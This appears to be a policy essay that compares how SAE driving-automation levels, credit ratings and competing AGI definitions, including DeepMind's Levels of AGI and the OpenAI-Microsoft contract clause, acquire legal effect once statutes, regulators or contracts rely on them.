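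NHTSA first released the data in June 2022. Over about ten months, companies had reported 392 crashes involving Level 2 systems. Tesla reported 273 of them and Honda 90. Companies had also reported 130 crashes involving higher levels of automation, 62 of them from Waymo.

These figures don't show which cars are safer. The order doesn't require companies to report the miles each fleet drove, so nobody can turn the counts into rates. Far more Level 2 cars were on the road, and companies had to report much less serious crashes for the higher levels. Tesla's cars also send crash data to the company automatically. A manufacturer without that connection may hear of a crash only if a customer complains, so it reports fewer crashes.

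The levels recorded in the data are also unreliable. NHTSA warns that under earlier versions of the order, some manufacturers and operators reported Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, and others made the opposite mistake.

Public reports can omit the details readers most want. Tesla said driver assistance was engaged when one of its cars crossed the median in a fatal crash in New Jersey, but the details were redacted (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*).

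Tesla told the utilities commission that a driver using its system is seven times less likely to have an accident. It also suggested that the commission could use the federal reports instead of requiring its own. But the federal reports omit mileage, so they can't be used to check the claim. The quarterly reports Waymo proposed would have included mileage. Even that would not be enough to verify the claim, because people may switch the system on where driving is easy, and an alert driver prevents some of the crashes the system would have caused.

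### "Level 2+"

SAE's Level 2 covers both a car that keeps its lane on a motorway and one that turns left across traffic in a city. The driver is responsible for everything in both cars, but the second does so much that the driver may have little to do for long stretches. By August 2026, some Tesla owners were using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips while remaining legally in control, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips*.

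Koopman thinks the law should not be relaxed here. In *Regulating Automated Vehicles with Human Drivers* (2021), a blog essay, Koopman accuses the industry of using a "Level 2 loophole" to put test platforms on public roads without oversight. Koopman proposed that legislators define "Level 2+" as Level 2 plus the ability to get through junctions or interchanges, and apply to it whatever rules they apply to Level 3.

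The argument for grouping Level 2 with Level 3 is that they make similar demands on human attention, even though SAE puts a person in charge of one and a machine in charge of the other. Someone who supervises a Level 2 system that nearly always works becomes complacent, loses track of the traffic and reacts slowly when the system fails. A Level 3 user has a related problem, since they must take over after doing something else. Koopman made this case to Congress in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023), which also described these partly automated features as a convenience that does not contribute to safety, a description Tesla would dispute.

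SAE never meant its levels to rank safety, so it is unfair to blame its engineers because the levels don't do so. Koopman (2022), in *Simplified Proposal for Vehicle Automation Modes*, also notes that a higher number doesn't necessarily mean a safer car. Legislators don't have the same defense. If the levels don't track danger, a state can't justify exempting Level 2 on the ground that it is less dangerous. It needs some other reason, such as the presence of a responsible driver, and whether that driver can really do the job is the point in dispute.

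Other objections to the proposal are stronger. A regulator can easily check whether a system handles junctions, but this is an imperfect proxy for driver inattention, because a motorway system that works for hours can also lull its driver. A manufacturer might disable turns at junctions to escape the rules without making drivers any more attentive. California also designed its testing permits for fleets with professional test drivers. Applying them unchanged to a feature in hundreds of thousands of private cars would amount to a ban, so a state that adopted Level 2+ would probably need to write new duties, starting with driver monitoring.

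Koopman's 2022 proposal would replace the numbers with modes based on the user's role, separating vehicles that the user drives with help, supervises, or may look away from, and those that need no user at all. *NHTSA/SAE's "levels" of robocars may be contributing to highway deaths* goes further, arguing that a numbered chart made driver assistance look like the foundation for driverless cars, and so steered both engineers and regulators. That is plausible, but driver assistance was also ready to sell, which gave companies a simpler reason to start with it.

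### Britain's self-driving test

Britain chose not to use the levels. The Law Commissions, which recommend law reform in England and Wales and in Scotland, published their joint report on automated vehicles in January 2022, and Parliament enacted much of it as the Automated Vehicles Act 2024.

The "self-driving test" in section 1 of the Act has two parts. The manufacturer must have designed or adapted the vehicle intending a feature to let it travel autonomously, and the vehicle must be able to do so "safely and legally". A vehicle travels autonomously if equipment controls it and no person, on board or at a distance, is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to stepping in immediately. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. Ministers must publish safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be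 at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

The government decides whether a vehicle qualifies and, if it does, authorises it. A company must then take responsibility for how the vehicle drives. The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who generally cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself. The user must take over when the car signals them to, and regains a driver's responsibilities once the warning period ends.

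The Commissions wanted a clear boundary between helping a driver and replacing one, because criminal liability would depend on it. SAE's levels describe a design and don't require it to be safe, so a level alone could not justify releasing a person from responsibility. SAE also expects a Level 3 user to notice some obvious vehicle faults without a request from the system. The Commissions took seriously the evidence that people are bad at passive monitoring, and thought it fairer to expect a user-in-charge to respond only to a clear demand to take over.

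The drawback is that someone has to decide what "acceptably safe" means for each system that applies. A manufacturer can easily look up the definition of Level 3, but can't know in advance whether its car will satisfy the British government. A car that qualifies as Level 3 elsewhere may fail in Britain, so its maker faces a second assessment. The approach is also slow because the Act needs a large body of secondary rules. In June 2025 the government was aiming to have the Act fully working in the second half of 2027, more than five years after the report.

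British law also depends on design intent, which is the first part of the test. The second part matters only to companies that want authorisation. If Tesla says that a British owner must watch the road, the car is not self-driving and the owner is the driver, just as in California. The test prevents companies from overstating what their cars can do but does little about those that understate it. For supervised systems, the Act relies mainly on marketing rules. Ministers can reserve particular terms for authorised vehicles, and it is an offence to promote a vehicle in a way likely to mislead people into thinking that it drives itself.

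### China writes rules for Level 2

China published its own national version of the levels in 2021. It is closely related to SAE's, but the Chinese government can revise it without waiting for an American committee. China has also begun to regulate Level 2 directly. In April 2025, weeks after a fatal crash involving a Xiaomi car whose driver-assistance system had been on, the industry ministry told manufacturers not to advertise driver assistance as autonomous driving.

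In September 2025 the ministry published a draft mandatory safety standard for Level 2 systems, planned to take effect in January 2027. The draft treats systems that follow a navigation route as a separate class from those that only hold a lane, and requires cars to check that the driver is paying attention. Like Koopman's Level 2+, it singles out the systems that do most of the driving, but it sets technical requirements for the cars instead of moving them into the Level 3 regime.

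Level 3 still needs separate permission. Volkswagen's Chinese business obtained a permit to test a Level 3 system in the city of Hefei in October 2026 and aims to deliver cars in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*). A Chinese manufacturer that stays at Level 2 would avoid that permit, but under the draft it would still have to prove that its system keeps the driver attentive.

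## Credit ratings: measured effects of writing a private scale into regulation

Credit ratings are an older private scale that governments wrote into regulation, and economists have measured what followed.

### From opinions to legal lines

John Moody introduced letter grades for railroad bonds in 1909. A grade was an opinion about how likely the borrower was to repay, and investors could ignore it. Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch grade bonds from AAA for the safest down to D for those in default. Investors call bonds rated BBB- or better "investment grade" and the rest "high yield" or "junk".

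Bank regulators gave credit ratings legal effect during the Depression. *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (Partnoy, 1999) dates the first formal rule to 1931, when the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, let them value bonds rated BBB or higher at cost but required them to write down lower-rated bonds. In 1936 the Comptroller barred banks from buying "distinctly and predominantly speculative" securities, and a footnote referred to "recognized rating manuals" for the phrase's meaning. More than 1,000 of the roughly 2,000 publicly traded bond issues failed this test.

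Bankers protested, and the Missouri Bankers Association called the delegation to private agencies "unprecedented in our history". The Comptroller answered that a bank's directors were still responsible for its investments. But the ruling had already changed how issuers behaved by giving them a reason to get bonds graded before putting them on the market. Previously, agencies had graded bonds only after they were on the market.

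The Securities and Exchange Commission built the modern system with its 1975 capital rule for brokers, which favoured bonds with high ratings from a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization", a phrase the rule did not define. Other regulators adopted the phrase. *Tiebreaker* (Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann, 2009) reports that by the 2000s a US life insurer needed over three times as much capital for a BB bond as for a BBB bond. Institutions with rating-based limits on their holdings owned more than half of all corporate bonds.

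These rules worked like an extreme form of dynamic reference, because regulators accepted each new grade as it came out and the agencies could change their methods without permission. The rules also generally treated the agencies' grades as equivalent, although only Moody's took account of how much investors would recover after a default.

### The "regulatory license"

Partnoy argues that such rules give the agencies something to sell besides information. A good grade spares an issuer or investor a legal burden, and the agency can charge for this even if the grade conveys no information. Partnoy calls this benefit a "regulatory license".

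Partnoy illustrates the argument with an invented company that grades meat. At first, shoppers pay for its grades only because they are accurate. Then the government allows people to buy only meat that an approved company has graded A. The approved companies can charge more because they have few competitors. They can also give an A to meat full of fat and filler, as long as they keep the government's approval.

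Partnoy used this to explain why the agencies were thriving in the 1990s despite failing to predict several large defaults. Thomas McGuire, a senior executive at Moody's, shared some of this concern and in 1995 blamed regulators' use of ratings for a "chronic sickness" in the business.

The main reply is that ratings do carry information. Bongaerts and colleagues tested how well ratings predicted defaults a year ahead, using a measure where random grading scores zero and perfect grading 100%. Moody's scored 77.9%, S&P 76.5% and Fitch 71.8%. Partnoy had already objected to this kind of evidence, arguing that agencies often downgrade a borrower after the bad news is public, and that a downgrade itself pushes down the bond's price.

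Both sides could be right, since a grade can be informative and also have value because of its legal effect. To separate these two sources of value, economists need cases where a grade's legal effect changes but the information it conveys doesn't.

### What the legal effect is worth

In February 2003, the SEC recognised a fourth rating agency, Dominion Bond Rating Service (DBRS). Kisgen and Strahan (2010), in *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?*, found that the bond yields of firms rated by DBRS then moved towards the level that the DBRS rating implied. A DBRS rating one notch higher went with a fall of 0.39 percentage points in a firm's cost of debt, or $390,000 a year on $100 million of debt.

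Kisgen and Strahan found that the SEC's approval of DBRS affected yields mainly where DBRS was more generous than the other agencies. This fits the legal explanation better than the idea that approval persuaded investors DBRS was good at its job. An extra favourable rating can qualify a bond for easier treatment, while an extra unfavourable one often doesn't change how the bond is treated. If approval had worked by increasing investors' trust in DBRS, its unfavourable ratings should have raised yields about as much as its favourable ones lowered them.

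Bongaerts and colleagues studied a similar asymmetry. Moody's and S&P rated almost every large US corporate bond, and Fitch usually supplied the third opinion, if there was one. Under the most common rule, a bond with two ratings took the lower one, and a bond with three took the middle one. A third rating could therefore help a bond but never hurt it:

| Moody's | S&P | Fitch | Rating the rule uses | Class |
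|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ba1 (equivalent to BB+) | BBB- | None | BB+ | Junk |
| Ba1 | BBB- | BBB- | BBB- | Investment grade |
| Ba1 | BBB- | BB+ | BB+ | Junk |

One study used bond prices from 2002 to 2008 to measure the effect of adding a Fitch rating to a bond already rated by Moody's and S&P. When Moody's and S&P were on opposite sides of the investment-grade line, the bond's yield differed by about 41 basis points depending on which side Fitch chose. Elsewhere on the scale, the study found no significant effect on yields from adding a Fitch rating. Fitch's ratings also did not improve on the other agencies' predictions of default.

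A bond was about twice as likely to get a Fitch rating when Moody's and S&P put it on opposite sides of the investment-grade line, so that Fitch could break the tie. Fitch also seems to have been more generous in these cases. When Moody's and S&P disagreed, adding a Fitch rating improved the bond's regulatory grade about 65% of the time, but about 85% of the time when they disagreed about whether it was investment grade. Bongaerts and colleagues treat this as suggestive evidence that issuers were shopping for ratings.

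Issuers chose when to go to Fitch, so this was not a clean experiment, as the authors acknowledge. Regulation also can't account for all of the 41 basis points, because many mutual funds' charters limit them to investment-grade bonds and major bond indices use the same cutoff. The figure measures the combined effect of everyone's reliance on the cutoff, and the share due to regulation is unknown.

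### When the grades themselves change

The first two studies measure the value of a grade. *CMBS Subordination, Ratings Inflation, and Regulatory-Capital Arbitrage* (Stanton and Wallace, 2012) examines whether legal advantages also changed what a grade meant.

One study examined commercial mortgage-backed securities, which are backed by bundles of loans on offices, shops, hotels and similar property. A bank divides each bundle into layers, and losses hit the lowest layer first. A layer's "subordination" is the share of the bundle that can be lost before that layer loses anything, so a AAA layer with 15% subordination loses nothing until losses on the bundle exceed 15%. The rating agencies decide how much subordination each grade requires.

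Until January 2002, a US bank needed 8 cents of capital for each dollar it held in investment-grade layers of securitized loans. Regulators then cut the requirement to 1.6 cents for layers rated AA or AAA, but generally kept it at 8 cents for the underlying loans. So a bank needed four-fifths less capital if it held highly rated securities instead of whole loans.

After regulators cut capital requirements for AA and AAA commercial mortgage securities, yields on these securities fell relative to those on corporate bonds with the same grades. Yields on lower-rated mortgage securities, which got no such cut, did not fall by a comparable amount. Agencies also began upgrading commercial mortgage securities to AA or AAA more readily than residential ones, whose capital rules had not changed. This gap was widest in 2001 and 2002 and shrank sharply afterwards.

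The rating agencies required less and less subordination for the same grade. By 2007 about 95% of outstanding commercial mortgage securities were rated AA or better, up from 86% nine years earlier. Stanton and Wallace found no improvement in the safety of the loans that would justify the lower requirements. They calculate that the senior layers of most 2005 deals would have had no losses if the deals had used the subordination levels of 2000.

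This is strong evidence that the grades became more lenient, but weaker evidence that the 2002 rule was the cause. Subordination had been falling since about 1997, and regulators' work on the change well before it took effect can explain only part of that earlier decline. In addition, the rule applied to banks, which held only 8.5% of these securities in 2007. Insurers held about half, and their capital charge for AA and AAA securities was 0.3% both before and after the rule. Insurers already had a good reason to prefer rated securities to whole loans, so capital rules may still be the cause, but the 2002 change is probably given too much weight.

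### Taking the ratings out again

By the financial crisis of 2008, some firms openly used ratings-based rules to reduce their capital. The insurer AIG had sold $379 billion of default protection to financial institutions to give them "regulatory capital relief rather than risk mitigation", in the words of its 2007 accounts, as quoted by the Treasury's Office of Financial Research. White (2009) urged the Senate to end the ratings' "force of law", arguing that bond buyers are mostly institutions that can judge risk for themselves.

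Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal agencies to replace every reference to credit ratings in their regulations with another standard of creditworthiness. As Mollengarden notes, the Act let each agency choose the standard it thought appropriate.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, whose 1931 rule had started the practice, tried to soften the ban. Its acting head, John Walsh, asked Congress to permit limited use of ratings, according to *OCC seeking change to rating ban in Dodd-Frank, reveals Walsh*. The office issued its replacement rule in 2012. The SEC (2014) removed ratings from its financial rules for brokers two years later. It was still removing references from other rules in June 2023, "almost thirteen years" after the Act (Peirce, 2023, *Statement on Final Rule to Implement Section 939A(b) of the Dodd-Frank Act*). The 2023 change replaced ratings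 with a test based on credit risk models in rules against manipulating prices during a securities offering (Lizarraga, 2023).

The Office of Financial Research's *Credit Ratings in Financial Regulation* (2016) sorts the replacements for credit ratings into three groups: written definitions of creditworthiness, models that regulators require, and assessments by third parties other than rating agencies. It found problems with each. According to the summary in ABA Banking Journal's *OFR Report* (2016), one problem was that the third parties could become something like more lightly regulated rating agencies.

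Partnoy had proposed basing regulation on credit spreads, the extra yield that investors demand on a risky bond. Spreads are harder for a single company to manipulate, but Stanton and Wallace's results suggest that other regulations can distort them. If the 2002 capital rule did push down yields on AAA mortgage securities, a regulation based on spreads would have treated that drop as a fall in risk.

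The best evidence on replacing ratings comes from a 2009 reform that was not a result of Dodd-Frank. American insurance regulators stopped using ratings to set capital requirements for mortgage-backed securities and used third-party estimates of expected losses instead. *Rethinking the Use of Credit Ratings in Capital Regulations* (Hanley and Nikolova, 2013) also examines this change. The new system required enough capital to cover the expected loss on a security but not enough for a worse outcome. An insurer that valued a bond at 60 cents on the dollar because it expected to get 60 cents back might need hardly any capital to cover the risk of getting only 40.

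Becker and Opp (2013), in *Regulatory reform and risk-taking*, calculate that by 2012 insurers needed $3.73 billion of capital for mortgage securities, compared with $19.36 billion under the old system. Becker, Opp and Saidi (2022), in *Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry*, found that insurers became much more likely to keep downgraded mortgage securities than other downgraded assets, especially if they were short of capital. By 2015 mortgage securities made up 40% of insurers' high-yield assets, according to an earlier draft by Becker and colleagues.

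The estimates were not necessarily less accurate than ratings. But the regulators had asked for the expected loss, and a capital rule must also account for how severe losses could be. Removing the private scale did not fix that, and it saved the industry a lot of money.

### Who pays the grader

Bond issuers pay the agency that rates them, so a strict agency can lose business to a lenient one. But most organizations that write AI scales don't earn a fee for each system graded. SAE, for instance, doesn't grade cars, so it has no reason to make Level 4 easier to reach in order to win customers. Of the effects seen with credit ratings, competition through lenient grading is therefore the least likely to recur with AI scales.

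Self-grading could be worse than grading by rating agencies. Carmakers choose the level of their own driving systems and AI developers grade their own models, so there may be no independent grader. A rating agency at least has some reputation to protect, and investors can eventually check its ratings by counting defaults. It is much harder to check afterwards whether a company gave its own system the right level.

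The finding most likely to carry over is that a grade becomes especially valuable near a legal threshold, even if it adds no information. Bond issuers wanted to be above their threshold, whereas carmakers could avoid permits by staying below theirs. The question of fees would arise again if a law required developers to hire evaluators from a government-approved list, because those evaluators would be in much the same position as the rating agencies.

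## Levels of AGI and the contract that turned on a definition

Regulators gave credit ratings their legal effect. The definition of AGI acquired one through Microsoft's contract with OpenAI.

The term AGI is older than OpenAI. Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 article on military technology to describe systems that rival the human brain and can do almost any industrial or military job that would otherwise need human intelligence. From 2001, Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised it among computer scientists to mean a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Neither definition specifies which people or which tasks. That vagueness is workable in research, but not in a contract that uses the term to divide revenue between two companies.

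### DeepMind's levels

In November 2023 a group at Google DeepMind proposed replacing the single finishing line with a series of levels. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, reviewed nine existing definitions and drew six principles from them:

- Judge what a system can do, not how it does it. It needn't be conscious or work like a brain.
- Measure generality (how many kinds of task it can do) as well as performance (how well it does them).
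- Include "metacognitive" tasks, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, but don't require a robot body.
- Count what a system could do, even if nobody has deployed it.
- Test it on tasks that people value in real life, even if these are harder to score.
- Define stages on the way to AGI instead of one endpoint.

The principle about deployment matters most for law. If the definition of AGI required machines to have replaced some share of workers, a company could postpone the label by not releasing its best system.

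The levels rate systems on both performance and generality. Above Level 1, performance is measured against adults who already have the skill, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of people fluent in English.

| Level | Performance | Example of a narrow system | General systems, as rated in September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | Not applicable |
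| 1, emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2, competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3, expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4, exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue | None |
| 5, superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None |

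"Levels of AGI" gives a general system the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In 2023 it rated ChatGPT "competent" at short essays and simple coding but "emerging" at mathematics and most other tasks, so ChatGPT counted as "emerging AGI" overall. A September 2025 revision renamed Level 4, formerly "virtuoso", but kept the 2023 ratings, which are now out of date.

Autonomy has a separate scale. At the lowest level, a person does everything. At the levels above, AI is first a tool, then a consultant that plays a substantial part only when someone calls on it, then an equal collaborator. At the next level it leads the work while a person gives guidance, and at the top it is a fully autonomous agent. Greater capability "unlocks" the higher levels, but people can still choose lower ones. For example, a driving school will still want a car with no automation even when fully automated cars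 are common.

### The comparison with driving

Morris and colleagues present SAE's driving levels as a model because their adoption "allowed for clear discussions of policy and progress". This is rather optimistic given what happened in California, but the AGI levels avoid two of the problems that arose there.

An SAE level combines what the car does and what the person must still do into one number. DeepMind's researchers rate capability and autonomy separately, so a regulator could distinguish a highly capable system that only answers questions from a mediocre one that acts by itself. SAE levels also depend on the manufacturer's stated intentions, which helped Tesla stay at Level 2. Under DeepMind's scale, a developer couldn't move an AI system out of the "competent" level by saying it had intended to build a less capable one.

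The drawback is that somebody has to measure the performance, and Morris and colleagues deliberately proposed no benchmark. They left open which tasks should count, what share of them a system must pass, and whether some, such as learning new skills, should be compulsory. They mentioned a 90% pass mark as an example but did not adopt it.

"Levels of AGI" describes a "living" benchmark, to which testers keep adding tasks. This is sensible in research, since nobody can list everything a general system might do. But a statute that cited such a benchmark would be making an extreme kind of dynamic reference. A model could enter or leave a legal category because testers had added fifty tasks the week before.

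It would also be easier to prove that a system hasn't reached a given level than to prove that it has, because a critic only needs to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. The researchers answer that at some point the remaining failures become too odd to matter in practice. That is reasonable, but a company with money at stake would dispute where that point is.

A system can also be capable of more than its users get from it. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as "expert" by the quality of its pictures, but thought it might be only "competent" in practice, because most people couldn't write the prompts that produced its best work. A legislature would have to choose between the two ratings. If it was worried about misuse, it should presumably choose the higher one, since skilled attackers would get more out of a system than the average customer.

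The levels also don't rank systems by danger. The researchers expect "expert AGI" to cause mass job losses but to carry less risk of botched work than the lower levels. They associate the most extreme risks with Levels 4 and 5. They also warn that the order in which a system acquires skills could matter, for instance if it became good at chemical engineering before ethical reasoning. Two models at the same level could therefore need quite different rules.

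### Two other definitions

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". OpenAI wrote the charter as a mission statement.

The charter's definition has the virtues of concerning results and of using the economy as a rough measure of them. Morris and colleagues object that some parts of intelligence have no clear market value, and that a system may have to be deployed before anyone can see what its work is worth. The word "most" is also ambiguous. It could mean most occupations, most tasks or most of the wage bill, and a system might meet one of these thresholds long before the others.

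OpenAI had its own five-level scale by 2024. Fortune (2024) pointed out that the scale included AI doing the work of a whole organisation, which DeepMind's did not, and that it was unclear where superintelligence would fit.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of its skills. The paper proposes testing AI much as psychologists test people. Its framework adapts the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into broad abilities based on a century of test results. Each of ten abilities is worth 10%, and a total of 100% is AGI.

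| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing and speech | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

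This is much closer to something a court could use, but the total would be easy to misuse. Because the total is a sum, strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. If a legislature thought 100% was too strict and wrote 90% into a statute, a system with full marks in nine abilities and no capacity to remember anything new would qualify. Instead of fixed automatic tests, Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks that anyone can assess by hand. This makes it harder for developers to train for the test, but in a lawsuit each side would bring its own assessor. They also say their score doesn't directly predict automation, so it would be a poor trigger for a law about jobs.

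### One model, three answers

GPT-5 is the newest model with a published score under this framework, which makes it the best available case for comparing the definitions. Developers had released stronger models by August 2026, but the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5.

GPT-5 did not qualify as AGI on the psychological test. It scored 57% overall, with full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, and zero for storing new memories.

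GPT-5's level on DeepMind's scale depends on whether a system must be able to learn new skills, which the researchers left open. Its marks in writing and mathematics suggest that it could match the median skilled adult at many tasks, so someone could make a decent case for "competent AGI" if most cognitive tasks are enough. If learning new skills is also required, its zero for memory probably keeps it at "emerging". The scores also don't convert neatly between the two frameworks, because DeepMind's compares the model with adults skilled at the task, while the other compares it with a well-educated adult.

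Deciding whether GPT-5 meets the charter's definition would require comparing it with human workers across most of the economy. The closest thing to an official answer is the agreement OpenAI and Microsoft signed two months after GPT-5's release, which treated AGI as not yet achieved. Both companies had a commercial interest in the answer, so the agreement is weak evidence about the model.

METR's *AGI*, a short survey by an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives its own, stricter definition of AGI as AI that can take over nearly all non-physical work and do it as well as an expert, even on projects that last for months. It also lists a test based on economic growth of 10%, which it attributes to Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft. Nadella may well have meant this sincerely, but one would also expect such a definition from Microsoft because it stood to lose rights once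 AGI arrived.

### Whether more evidence would settle it

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) argues that more evidence about AI won't settle these disagreements, because the competing definitions measure different things and there is no shared rule for deciding which one governs. Whoever sets the definition therefore also determines when someone can announce that AGI has arrived.

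The paper tests this on the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Aguilera Briones sorted existing definitions into families and checked whether the claim held under each, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. It held under a definition based only on task performance, but not under DeepMind's levels, the psychological test or a test of how efficiently a system learns new skills. Under an economic definition, the claim could not be judged without evidence that AI had replaced labour. People who reject the concept of AGI altogether refused the question.

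Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and did the scoring alone, and acknowledges that nobody has checked whether others would get the same results. The basic point is still hard to deny, because GPT-5 runs into the same problem.

The argument is weaker at the extremes. A calculator isn't AGI under any of the definitions, and a system that outperformed every human at everything would presumably be AGI under all of them. Better AI could therefore settle the question eventually. But people applying contracts and statutes usually need an answer earlier, when some of the definitions have been met and others haven't.

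### The clause

OpenAI and Microsoft announced their partnership in July 2019. According to OpenAI, Microsoft became its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI also planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. This was meant to let OpenAI raise money from its early products without giving an investor control of AGI.

The contract's definition became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page agreement defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The drafters took this wording from the charter almost unchanged, though they replaced "systems" with "a system". On a literal reading, a collection of specialised programs that together outperformed people could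 satisfy the charter's definition but not the contract's.

OpenAI's definition of AGI, written to inspire employees and reassure the public, now determined how long Microsoft could use the company's technology. The original terms apparently left the decision to OpenAI. *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation* (Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati) reported that Microsoft had access through 2030, and that the only risk to that access was a decision by OpenAI's board that its AI could outsmart humans.

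In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on a definition of AGI that was easier to measure. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a December 2024 report that the new agreement recognised AGI only once OpenAI had built systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors. Those profits came to about $100 billion.

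This test is a poor measure of intelligence, since a dull program with a huge market could pass it and a system that proved great theorems for free would fail. It makes more sense as a commercial term. Microsoft was one of those early investors, so it would lose its rights only once OpenAI had a system that could earn enough to pay Microsoft everything it was owed. The test still required judgment, because it reportedly depended on the "ability" to generate the profits, and two companies could disagree about a forecast nearly as easily as about intelligence.

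In October 2025 the companies changed the procedure again. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's announcement did not specify who would choose or pay the experts, or what evidence they would consider. The history of rating agencies shows how much these details matter.

On 27 February 2026, after OpenAI announced new investors, OpenAI and Microsoft jointly stated that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for applying it were unchanged. Two months later they amended the agreement again. OpenAI's summary (OpenAI, 2026) doesn't mention AGI. Under the amended terms it describes, Microsoft's licence has a fixed end date and OpenAI's payments are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

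| Subject | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI, but exclusive only until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Microsoft's access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
| Where OpenAI could sell access to its models for use in other software | Only on Microsoft's cloud, Azure, until AGI | On any cloud |
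| Sharing of revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | OpenAI pays Microsoft through 2030, up to a cap, and Microsoft stops paying OpenAI |
| Deciding whether AGI had arrived | OpenAI declares, the panel verifies | Not mentioned |

Willison infers that the clause no longer applies, and The Decoder reported the same. They are probably right about everything that matters commercially. Aguilera Briones is more careful, noting that the public documents don't show whether the panel still has any function or why the companies changed the terms. Microsoft's access to research methods may still depend on AGI, since the April summary doesn't cover that access.

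### Why the power to decide was worth bargaining over

Under the early terms, OpenAI's board decided whether the company had reached AGI, and OpenAI had the most to gain from an early declaration. A declaration would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to the technology at about the time it became most valuable. Microsoft had paid for much of the work and would have kept only what it had already earned.

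OpenAI had reason not to abuse this power, since it still needed Microsoft's computers and a doubtful declaration would presumably have led straight to court. But the power could help OpenAI in negotiations even if the board never used it. Microsoft had built products such as Copilot on OpenAI's models, and it couldn't plan for 2030 with much confidence while OpenAI's board could end the arrangement by declaring that the company had achieved AGI.

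The October 2025 terms changed who would judge whether AGI had arrived and made that judgment less consequential for Microsoft. Microsoft would keep using OpenAI's models through 2032 whether or not AGI arrived. It also held about 27% of OpenAI's new for-profit company, a stake worth roughly $135 billion. If a declaration of AGI had stopped OpenAI from sharing revenue, Microsoft would still have owned part of the company that kept the money.

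OpenAI had good reasons to want an early declaration of AGI. It would have stopped sharing revenue with Microsoft, could have sold access through other clouds and could have kept its research methods to itself. Microsoft mostly had reasons to want a late declaration, though an early one would apparently have lifted a restriction on it. The new terms let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with other partners, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before a declaration, its models would be subject to compute thresholds.

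The companies seem to have found it easier to stop relying on a definition of AGI than to agree on one. Accountants can apply a fixed date and a payment cap without deciding what intelligence is. The change also simplified OpenAI's position, since it could now discuss its progress towards AGI without every statement bearing on a contract.

The two companies could rewrite the clause whenever it became inconvenient, and did, because they were the only parties to the contract. A government that puts AGI into a statute can't fix a mistake as quickly. As Aguilera Briones observes, a country that adopts someone else's definition has no comparable say in later revisions.

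### What legislatures have done with the words

Legislators have used these terms much less than companies have. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would define "artificial superintelligence" as a system that can work autonomously for long periods in open-ended settings, match or exceed people across most cognitive domains or tasks, and potentially alter itself in ways that might escape human control. A system that could easily be modified to meet all three conditions would also qualify.

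On DeepMind's scale, matching skilled people at most cognitive tasks is roughly "competent AGI", or Level 2. Superintelligence, which means outperforming everyone, is Level 5. The senators' definition of superintelligence therefore starts about three levels lower on capability, although it adds conditions about autonomy and self-modification. A judge who consulted the research literature to interpret the word could be badly misled.

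The bill would require developers to submit a model for testing based on the amount of compute used to train it, not on whether it meets this definition. It treats superintelligence mainly as something for the Department of Energy to study and plan for.

The defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, takes a similar approach, ordering the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, including systems that might approach or reach AGI. Officials can study a vague concept without much harm, since no company gains or loses a right when a system qualifies as AGI. The executive order of September 2026 that made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's name for AI did not create a capability test either.

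No law appears to cite "Levels of AGI". That is probably for the best while the levels have no agreed benchmark, because an agency or a court would have to invent one to apply the law.

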